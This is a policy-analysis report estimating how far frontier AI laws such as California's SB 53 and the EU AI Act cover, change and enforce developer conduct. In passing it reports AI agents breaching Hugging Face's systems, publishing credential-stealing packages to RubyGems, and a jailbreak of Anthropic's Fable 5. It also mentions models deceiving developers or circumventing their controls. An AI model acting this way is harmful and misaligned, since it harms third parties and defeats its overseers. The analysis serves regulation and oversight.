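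The duty may not cover the unreleased model at all. It applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether this model was above that threshold.

Legislators had narrowed the definition on purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists amendments made in response to opponents. One reduced some incident categories to events that result in harm, and another dropped all models below the compute threshold. A bill's amendment history is a quick way to see where its coverage is limited, because opponents tend to attack the provisions that would affect them most.

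### The EU dispute over models not yet on the market

OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises two serious doubts about the EU duty, so OpenAI's report doesn't establish that the AI Act covers such events and California's law doesn't.

The act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems (finished products built on models). The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines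 add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules, so any estimate should give its reading a lot of weight.

The other doubt is whether the act covers the unreleased model. Broadly, its duties apply to models that a provider has "placed on the market" in the EU, and OpenAI said this model was not intended for public release. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on July 9, while the incident was underway but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Because the act covers incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly," the Institute thinks Sol's part in the attack brought the whole incident within the duty, including what the unreleased model did.

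That argument would not work for an incident involving only unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the rule cannot be enforced until launch. Even on this reading, the rule might not cover a model that the company always meant to keep for itself. The companies' conduct suggests that some read the duty narrowly. OpenAI did not report an incident from May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such hacks.

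### Putting a number on C

To calculate C, the analyst lists the conduct of concern and divides the number of items the rule covers by the total. Suppose the concern is that developers will not tell governments when their models break into other people's systems. Companies have disclosed about eleven such cases from 2026: three involving OpenAI's models (at Hugging Face, RubyGems and an Australian government health portal), four involving Anthropic's, three involving Google's and one involving Meta's. Public accounts mention no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so three of SB 53's four categories cover none of these cases.

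That leaves deception. For illustration, suppose a typical case has a 60% chance of involving deception, an 80% chance of falling outside the evaluation exclusion, and a 20% chance of demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk, with each chance measured on the cases that pass the test before it. Then

C = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.096

or about one case in eleven. If Cal OES treats other cases as it treated Hugging Face, C is close to 0. These three probabilities are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on any one of them. When a definition requires several uncertain things at once, C will be low even if each seems fairly likely.

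For the EU, C depends mainly on which legal reading prevails. Under the literal definition of a serious incident, C is about 0. If the Commission's broader definition holds but at least one model involved must already be on the market, C depends on how many of the eleven cases meet that condition, and is 0.36 if four do. If the duty also reaches internal models, C is close to 1. An analyst who gave these readings probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% would get an average of 0.38. It would be better to report all three values, because the Commission or a court will eventually choose one reading and the average will then be wrong.

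The choice of denominator matters just as much. The eleven cases are only those that companies disclosed. The Institute for Law & AI cites an Axios report that investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere are looking into tens of thousands of episodes of potentially problematic model behavior. If the denominator included all of these episodes, C for the reporting duty would be much smaller under any of the current laws.

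Each duty in a law has its own trigger, so each has its own C. SB 53 reaches most of the public releases by the largest American developers, so C for its transparency reports is probably above 0.9 if those releases are the conduct of concern. For its duty to report break-ins, C is 0.1 or less. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk fill part of the gap, but a developer only has to summarize the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can report less to the state by assessing less.

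### Proposals to widen California's definition

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably most of the eleven cases, but it would not cover stolen weights or a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems.

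The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend an updated incident definition that covers loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face breach. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), the order also revives the idea of a "kill switch," which was part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. On November 18, the state published its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

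The Institute for Law & AI has proposed the most detailed amendments. Developers would have to report theft of unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattacks, and any case where a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. They would also have to report near misses, and the duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The proposal mostly replaces judgments with events that an outsider could verify, so it would raise C and make it easier to estimate.

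The Office of Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft federal bill from June, took a similar approach before the breach. It lists behaviors such as evading human oversight and obtaining unauthorized access. It exempts behavior that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, provided the model is not in production use and the behavior doesn't indicate what the model would do in production.

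Until California enacts an amendment, the narrow definition determines C, and the proposals are best treated as separate scenarios.

### Avoiding the threshold

A company can also reduce coverage by changing what it does so that the rule no longer applies. Developers may be able to do this under the frontier AI laws because those laws depend on the number of operations used in training, with thresholds of 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the American states. Whether a developer can stay below a threshold depends on which operations count toward it.

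SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, so the law covers the model. If the law counted only the original run, the developer could stay below the threshold by doing more of the training later. The law also applies from the start of training, because it covers anyone who has begun a run and intends to use that much compute.

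In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) list work that a narrow count of cost or compute would leave out, including preparing training data and training versions the developer later discards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project, except resources that others have released for free and work done purely to reduce risks to society. They suggest still counting a developer's own recent open releases, because the developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the earlier work.

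The most important loophole is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one. The new model gains much of the stronger model's ability with far less computation. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from.

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it internal, and uses it to distill a smaller model with 4 × 10^25 operations, which it releases. SB 53 does not mention a teacher model's compute, so on a plain reading the smaller model falls below the threshold and needs no transparency report. The larger model needs none either, because the developer never deployed it. The developer therefore has none of the duties attached to release, even though the public is using a model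 derived from a frontier one. Its framework and internal-use summaries must still cover the larger model.

The EU's rules are harder to avoid this way. The smaller model is above 10^25 operations anyway, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The act's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the total, though they don't mention the compute used to train the model that generated it.

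California's $500 million revenue cutoff includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid it by splitting itself up. But a startup with $5 billion from investors and $200 million in revenue is exempt from the framework duty. Because the cutoff applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that passes it in March does not owe the heavier duties until the following January. An earlier version of the bill set the cutoff at $100 million. Casper and colleagues recommend that cost and compute should each trigger a rule separately, so that a developer can't escape by keeping one of them low. California's heavier duties apply only when both compute and revenue are high, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold.

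Keeping a model internal is the easiest way to avoid release-based duties. Many companies will do this for some time anyway, since they are often the first users of their best models. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. If so, C for release-based duties will fall over time even if nobody is trying to avoid them.

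Leading developers are less likely to avoid SB 53 by training a smaller model, because its duties cost little compared with the commercial value of a better model. A company close to the threshold might do it, and an analyst can adjust C to account for that. If C is 0.8 on a plain reading and companies would move 15% of the covered conduct out of the rule's reach, C becomes 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68. Training a smaller model is also a change in behavior caused by the rule, so the analyst should record it separately as a side effect.

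### Looking for clustering below the line

In other fields, economists detect avoidance by looking for bunching, a cluster of firms just below a rule's threshold. They plot the number of firms of each size, fit a smooth curve to the sizes far from the threshold, and compare the actual counts near it with the curve. If firms limit their size to escape the rule, there are more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a sharp drop in the number of French firms at 50 employees, the size at which many labor laws start to apply.

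The test needs a large sample. If the curve predicts 200 firms just below the threshold and there are 400, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. If a curve predicts 3 AI models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations and an analyst finds 6, that is also double the prediction, but chance alone would produce 6 or more about one time in twelve, assuming models arrive independently. Many developers also don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by more than the width of the cluster. The size of frontier models also changes so fast that there is no stable curve to compare them with.

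With only a handful of developers, looking at individual cases is more useful. An analyst can check whether a company replaced a planned large training run with a smaller one plus distillation, or stopped publishing compute figures after a law passed. The itemized compute reports that Casper and colleagues recommend, with a justification for every exclusion, would make this much easier.

The number of models above the thresholds should rise quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have crossed 10^26. They expect the number added to grow each year. If a rule instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

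C may not rise even if more models cross the compute threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. The Institute for Law & AI expects models trained with less than 10^26 operations to surpass today's frontier soon. A fixed threshold would then cover many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. An estimate of C for 2028 should therefore assume the present thresholds unless there is a specific reason to expect an amendment.

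## Estimating what developers would do without the rule

Nobody can observe the gap (G) directly, because it depends on what developers would do without the rule. An analyst has to build it from what they do now and a judgment about where they are heading. The work has four steps:

1. Split the rule into separate demands that a developer either meets or doesn't.
2. Score each covered developer on each demand, using its public documents.
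3. Weight the scores by each developer's share of frontier releases.
4. Project the result forward to the period when the rule will apply.

Without the last step, the result is only a snapshot of current practice.

### Scoring developers from public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for the scoring. It breaks the eight commitments that AI companies made in 2023 on safety testing, security and transparency into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. It then scores all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. They disagreed mostly because the commitments were vague. Similar disagreements in scoring a statute are a warning, because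 if two careful readers can't agree on whether a company meets a demand, its lawyers can probably argue that it does.

The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. This average counts Apple as heavily as OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to frontier AI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. If the six accounted for 90% of frontier releases (an assumption for illustration), weighting by releases would raise the average to 71% and reduce the shortfall from 47 to 29 percentage points.

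G also varies widely from one demand to the next. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, so a rule requiring this would have had a G of zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, so a rule requiring that would have had a G of 14 out of 16, or 0.88, before weighting. A single G for a whole law would average these figures and be inaccurate for both requirements.

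Two of the study's results show how such scores can mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-made content, but many of them make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average score was 84%. When calculating G, an analyst should drop the companies that don't make them, because the rule doesn't cover their conduct.

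The other result is that eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly for security reasons. If a rule requires companies to publish their security practices, a zero is a real shortfall. But if it requires them to have good security, estimates of G based on public documents will tend to be too high, unless companies exaggerate what they do.

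For frontier AI laws, the most relevant documents are the developers' safety frameworks, most of which appeared after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

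It would be a mistake to read the median as a G of 0.82, because no frontier AI law demands everything on the list. The useful figures are those for criteria that resemble a legal duty. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, so a rule that asked only for a written decision process would change little. The gap is much wider for outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% on that criterion, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. Even Anthropic had promised only a check of whether it followed its own procedures. (SaferAI, the organization that did the scoring, had also helped G42 write its framework.)

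The same group has compared industry practice with the EU's Code of Practice. That comparison is a better starting point than the 65 criteria for estimating the effect of the EU rules, because developers who sign the Code will be judged by its measures.

The scores cover only published frameworks, so they leave out developers that published nothing. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised a framework in Seoul but had not produced one. They also name Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither made the promise nor published a framework. An analyst who averages only the twelve scores will underestimate G for any rule that also covers these developers.

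### Why a snapshot misleads

In the invented testing rule from the start of this report, developers would have arranged an outside test for 48 of the 80 covered releases without the rule, so G was 0.4. Suppose the 48 came from a count made last year and the rule takes effect in two years. If customers increasingly insist on outside tests, developers might by then be testing 64 of 80 releases anyway. G would be 0.2, and an estimate based on the old count would be twice the rule's real effect. If competition instead pushes developers to skip tests, they might test only 32 of 80. G would be 0.6, and the estimate would be a third too low.

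The error is largest for a rule that requires only what developers already do. If all 80 releases have a test today, but developers would have stopped testing 24 of them by the time the rule applied, the true G is 0.3. A snapshot gives a G of zero, which makes the rule look pointless.

To project future practice, an analyst needs at least two observations from different dates and some idea of why practice is changing. A practice that customers pay for will probably last, but one that a company adopted under public pressure after an accident may not.

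### Are voluntary commitments getting stronger or weaker?

By one measure, safety frameworks are spreading. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It adds that most risk management is still voluntary.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and coded 710 commitments. It counted a change as material if, for example, it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example.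 The next version compared progress only with "historical rates," which outsiders cannot check.

The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. With those included, developers loosened 230 commitments and strengthened or added 249. The balance also differed between companies. In its 2026 revision, Meta loosened 11 commitments and strengthened or added 70, while Anthropic loosened 56 and strengthened or added 30 when it moved to version 3.0 of its policy.

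For estimating G, the more useful figure is how often developers loosen an existing commitment at the next revision. The earlier versions in Zhu's pairs contained about 537 commitments, and developers loosened roughly 43% of them, or 32% if Anthropic's long documents are left out. If a rule would require something that developers now promise voluntarily, these figures are a rough starting estimate of the chance that the next revision loosens the promise. They probably overestimate how often a developer would fall short of the rule, since a loosened promise may still satisfy it.

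Zhu also checked whether developers' own accounts of their revisions, such as changelogs or blog posts, disclosed each change. Of 392 material changes in revisions that came with an account, 64% were either missing from it or mentioned too vaguely to identify, and 30% were missing entirely. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. People who rely on company announcements will therefore tend to think the frameworks are stronger than they are, so comparing the texts is more reliable.

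The study has serious limits. A language model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, coded the commitments independently. When two other models coded a sample, they agreed closely with Zhu on whether and how a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the developer had announced it, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. The 75% also includes changes that loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another; without them it is 70%. All of these figures describe documents, and a developer can soften a promise and still do what it had promised.

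Stelling and colleagues saw similar loosening in the two companies that revised their frameworks during the scoring. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's new version let it consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. This matters for projections because DeepMind can justify lowering its safeguards if a competitor does. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

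The evidence suggests that G for "publish a framework" is close to zero among the leading developers and likely to stay there, while G for "set precise thresholds and keep to them" is larger and, if anything, growing.

### Voluntary restraint in late 2026

Recent events make the snapshot harder to interpret. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach.

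Suppose a legislature were now considering a rule that developers must meet a security standard before starting a large training run. A snapshot from December 2026 would show at least one leading developer holding itself to something similar. But one delay doesn't establish a standing practice, and there are strong reasons to expect such a practice to be hard to sustain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the incentive problem in its title. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Amodei's essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

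An analyst should therefore give restraint of this kind partial credit. If there seems to be a 30% chance that a developer would still be showing this restraint when the rule applied, it should score 0.3 on the demand, not 1. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar distinction when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Amodei has himself asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities.

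### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies later agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

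The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The accord still belongs in the baseline for any later rule, because the baseline covers everything developers would do without that rule, whatever their reasons. The hard part is estimating how far they would keep their promise.

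The 2023 commitments are the obvious reference class. Five of the six signatories (all but xAI) also signed those, and they averaged 71% on Wang and colleagues' indicators. That figure can serve as a baseline even though it doesn't show that the promises caused the conduct. The auditor promise is more specific than most of the 2023 ones and has a date attached, which should make it more likely to be kept. But it is also more intrusive than publishing model capabilities, which companies do anyway. Until there is evidence from 2027, a 50% to 80% chance of the promise being kept seems reasonable.

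### Counting overlapping rules

Several measures now ask frontier developers to let outsiders check their work. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, at least where they can find qualified assessors. The paper lists Meta and Chinese companies among those that had not signed by January. The accord calls for an external auditor by the end of 2026, and Illinois requires an annual audit from 2028. These requirements differ, for instance in whether outsiders test a model or audit a company's controls, but a developer that has met two of them has much less left to do for the third.

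In an invented case, ten developers could each hire an outside auditor. Developers 1 and 2 would do so without any rule, and nothing would persuade 9 and 10. An EU rule, a voluntary accord and a state law would each move some of the others:

| Measure | Developers it would move on its own | Effect if counted first | Effect if counted last |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Accord | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 0 |
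| State law | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 1 |

Together the three measures lead six developers, numbers 3 to 8, to get an auditor. Adding up the first-place effects gives 14, which is too high, since only eight developers lacked an auditor at the start. Adding up the last-place effects gives 1, which is too low. If three governments each repealed their measure because it seemed to add almost nothing, six developers would lose their auditors.

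The right figure depends on the decision. A legislature deciding whether to pass the state law when the other two measures are already in place should use 1. Someone judging the whole package should use 6. To divide credit for the 6 among the three measures, an analyst can average each one's effect over every order in which they could be adopted, which gives the state law 3 and the others 1.5 each. These shares aren't estimates of what would happen if a particular measure were passed or repealed.

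The last-place effect also assumes that the other measures will stay in force, but a voluntary accord might lapse. If it did, only the state law would keep developer 7's auditor in place, so the law's effect would be 2. With even odds of a lapse, the expected effect is 1.5.

### Firms that move before the rule does

Companies often prepare for a rule before it takes effect. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 came into force. Zhu notes that the framework promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, in nearly the same words as the statute. An analyst who used Anthropic's practices on January 1, 2026 as the baseline would have counted this promise as existing practice and left it out of the law's effect.

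Starting the baseline from a date before companies expected the rule helps separate voluntary changes from preparation for it. Suppose 30% of developers met a demand before a bill looked likely to pass and 70% met it on the day the law took effect. If half of that rise was preparation for the law, the baseline is 50% and G is 0.5. Using 70% as the baseline would give 0.3. The share due to preparation is a guess, but companies' announcements, the dates of their documents and the behavior of similar firms outside the law's scope can help estimate it. For frontier AI, the early date is hard to choose. Most developers published their first frameworks after the Seoul summit of May 2024, but EU institutions had agreed on duties for the same models in December 2023, so some of what looks like voluntary practice may have been preparation for European law.

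Companies can also lobby until the rule requires only what they already do. Nearly everyone then complies on the day the law takes effect, just as they would if they had prepared early. Comparing when the bill and a company's documents changed usually shows which happened. If the company brought its documents closer to the bill's wording, the rule probably caused some of that change, even though it happened before the law took effect. If legislators brought the bill's wording closer to the company's documents, the lobbying removed the effect, and G for the final text really is small. Analysts should therefore score developers against the law as enacted, not the more ambitious version its sponsors introduced.

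The threat of a rule may change what developers do even if no rule follows. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures, while leaving room for laws later. If companies keep the accord's promises partly to avoid such laws, an estimate of what they would do without a law should allow for weaker compliance once Congress had clearly lost interest.

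### What a rule adds when most developers already comply

A rule that writes existing practice into law can still change conduct, by stopping developers who comply from giving up and by reaching those who never complied. Suppose 80% of releases meet a demand today, and without the rule a quarter of those would stop meeting it. Then

G = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4

which is twice what a snapshot would give. Half of that gap comes from future backsliding and half from laggards, and the two halves are not equally easy to close. A company that already runs a test only has to keep running it, while a laggard has to build the capacity from nothing. If the rule prevented 90% of the backsliding and brought in 40% of the laggards' releases, it would close 0.18 + 0.08, or 0.26, and more than two-thirds of its effect would come from developers who were complying when it passed.

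Whether a rule can keep developers from weakening their current practices depends on how much of the standard it fixes. SB 53 makes it hard for a large developer to stop publishing a framework, but still lets it loosen the contents if it publishes the new version and a justification. The EU's Code fixes more of the standard because it sets out what a framework should cover. It also requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

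So far there is no sign that California's duty has made revisions easier to follow. Of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers finished three before the law took effect and five afterward. They failed to identify 60% of the changes in the first group and 67% in the second, though eight revisions are too few to prove anything. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Developers could still weaken their frameworks, but regulators and competitors would see it as it happened, and analysts would have a much better record from which to estimate G.

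## Comparing the cost of complying with the cost of breaking the rule

Induced compliance (U) depends heavily on what developers would lose by ignoring the rule. Analysts tend to start with fines because they are the easiest loss to calculate, but for frontier developers, fines are often a small part of the total loss.

### The expected penalty

The standard model comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), an essay by an economist on how much governments should spend on catching offenders and how severely they should punish them. In this model, a firm breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. The expected loss is smaller than the fine because the firm may never have to pay it:

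expected penalty = P(detection) × P(sanction if detected) × fine ÷ (1 + r)^t

P(detection) is the chance that the regulator finds the violation. P(sanction if detected) is the chance that it can then prove the violation and decides to punish it. The last term accounts for delay, where t is the number of years before the firm pays and r is the annual return it can earn on the money in the meantime.

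Suppose a hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, and therefore a maximum EU fine of €600 million, skips an evaluation the EU requires. If the AI Office has a 25% chance of noticing and, once it notices, a 20% chance of proving the breach and imposing the maximum, the developer has a 5% chance of being fined, and the expected fine is €30 million. If the developer pays only after four years of investigation and appeals, and can earn 10% a year on its money, the expected fine is worth about €20.5 million today.

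In California, a developer certain to be sued and lose over a single violation would pay at most $1 million. The cap applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts them. Even 20 proven violations would cost less than the 5% chance of the maximum EU fine.

Nobody knows these probabilities well, so it is often more useful to calculate how likely a fine would have to be for the expected fine to exceed the cost of complying. The table shows this probability for three duties, ignoring any delay before the fine and treating a euro as equal to a dollar. The cost of the four-week delay is based on the assumption that the new model would add 10% to the developer's revenue, or about €38 million a week.

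| Cost of complying | Chance of the maximum EU fine that would outweigh it | Chance of a single $1 million fine in California that would outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a report: €0.5 million | 0.08% | 50% |
| Running an extra evaluation: €5 million | 0.8% | No chance is high enough |
| Delaying a release by four weeks: €153 million | 26% | No chance is high enough |

The EU's maximum fine is therefore easily large enough to make the developer write documents, but it would make the developer postpone a launch only if it were quite likely to be imposed. This is a good reason to estimate U separately for each duty.

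Delay looks even more expensive when estimated from real revenues. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If a new model accounted for a tenth of that revenue, a week's delay would cost about $130 million. This probably overstates the loss, because some customers would use an older model and switch later, and because revenue is not profit (Anthropic lost $23.3 billion that quarter). But the delay could cost more than this if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

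### Why firms obey when fines are small

Firms may obey a rule even when regulators seldom enforce it. In a 1988 paper, *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, Winston Harrington pointed out that US regulators rarely inspected polluters and rarely fined the violators they found, yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, because few firms would comply under such weak enforcement if fines were all that mattered.

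Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms differently depending on their record. Suppose complying costs a firm 10 a year. The regulator checks firms with a good record one year in five, and puts any violator it finds on a watch list without fining it. It checks firms on the list every year, fines violators 6, and removes a firm after one year of compliance. A firm that always violates ends up on the list permanently and pays 6 every year. A firm that complies only while it is on the list does better, because it spends 10 about once every six years, or about 1.7 a year on average. So the firm complies about one year in six, even though a fine of 6 alone would never persuade it to spend 10.

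In this example the watch list explains some compliance, but far less than the high rates that made the paradox puzzling. Its effect would also be weaker for frontier AI, because a regulator with ten developers to supervise can watch them all and has less leniency to offer as a reward.

The paradox may also be smaller than Harrington thought. The violation rates that Giles reports suggest that many American firms weren't complying at all. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian enforcement in 2006 and found that minor violations were common and serious ones rare. The Norwegian regulator could credibly threaten harsh punishment for serious violations, so the pattern was roughly what Becker's model predicts.

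Some managers would obey whatever the penalty. Van der Noll and Baarsma (2017), in *Compliance with cartel laws and the determinants of deterrence*, surveyed Dutch firms with at least 100 employees. They asked 248 managers and in-house lawyers to imagine discovering that their company had joined an illegal price-fixing agreement that raised their unit's turnover by 20%. Each respondent rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to end it under six different enforcement regimes. The results divide the respondents into three groups:

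- 46% gave the maximum score every time, whatever the penalties.
- 15% gave the same lower score every time.
- 39% changed their score with the regime.

Only the last group responded to enforcement. Larger fines on the company and on the manager personally both raised the scores. Increasing the company fine from 10% to 30% of turnover raised the estimated chance of a maximum score from 44% to 55%, a modest gain for tripling the fine. Employing a compliance officer had about the same effect as a personal fine of €700,000. The four frontier AI laws fine companies but not their executives, so they omit one of the two penalties that raised scores in this survey.

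These were answers to hypothetical questions, and people tend to describe themselves as more law-abiding than they are. Only about one firm in ten responded to the survey, and law-abiding firms may have been more willing to respond. Ending a cartel one has discovered is also easier than giving up one's own profitable plan. The 46% is better read as an upper limit on the share of firms that obey regardless of penalties than as an estimate of U.

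Firms can also suffer losses that no regulator imposes. Business customers may leave a developer that breaks safety law, particularly if they have regulators of their own. Investors may pay less for its shares, employees may quit or go to the authorities, and anyone the model harms may use the violation as evidence in a lawsuit. Most of these losses can occur once somebody discovers the violation, even if no regulator proves it or imposes a sanction. If discovery would cost the invented developer €200 million in lost business, a 25% chance of discovery adds €50 million to the expected loss, more than the €30 million expected fine.

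Regulators can also restrict access to a market. Suppose the invented developer earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU and the Commission forces it to withdraw its model there for 90 days. The developer could lose up to €1.2 billion in sales, so even a 2% chance of withdrawal adds about €25 million to the expected loss. The American state laws described here give regulators no comparable power.

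### The June 2026 export controls

The US government showed how strong this kind of leverage can be when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

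The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

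Anthropic resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. When it was ordered to do much the same thing, it complied within hours, even though it thought the order was wrong. In the terms of Becker's model, the order left nothing to detect or prove, and the loss was immediate.

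The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quickly report significant jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards), provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common industry standard.

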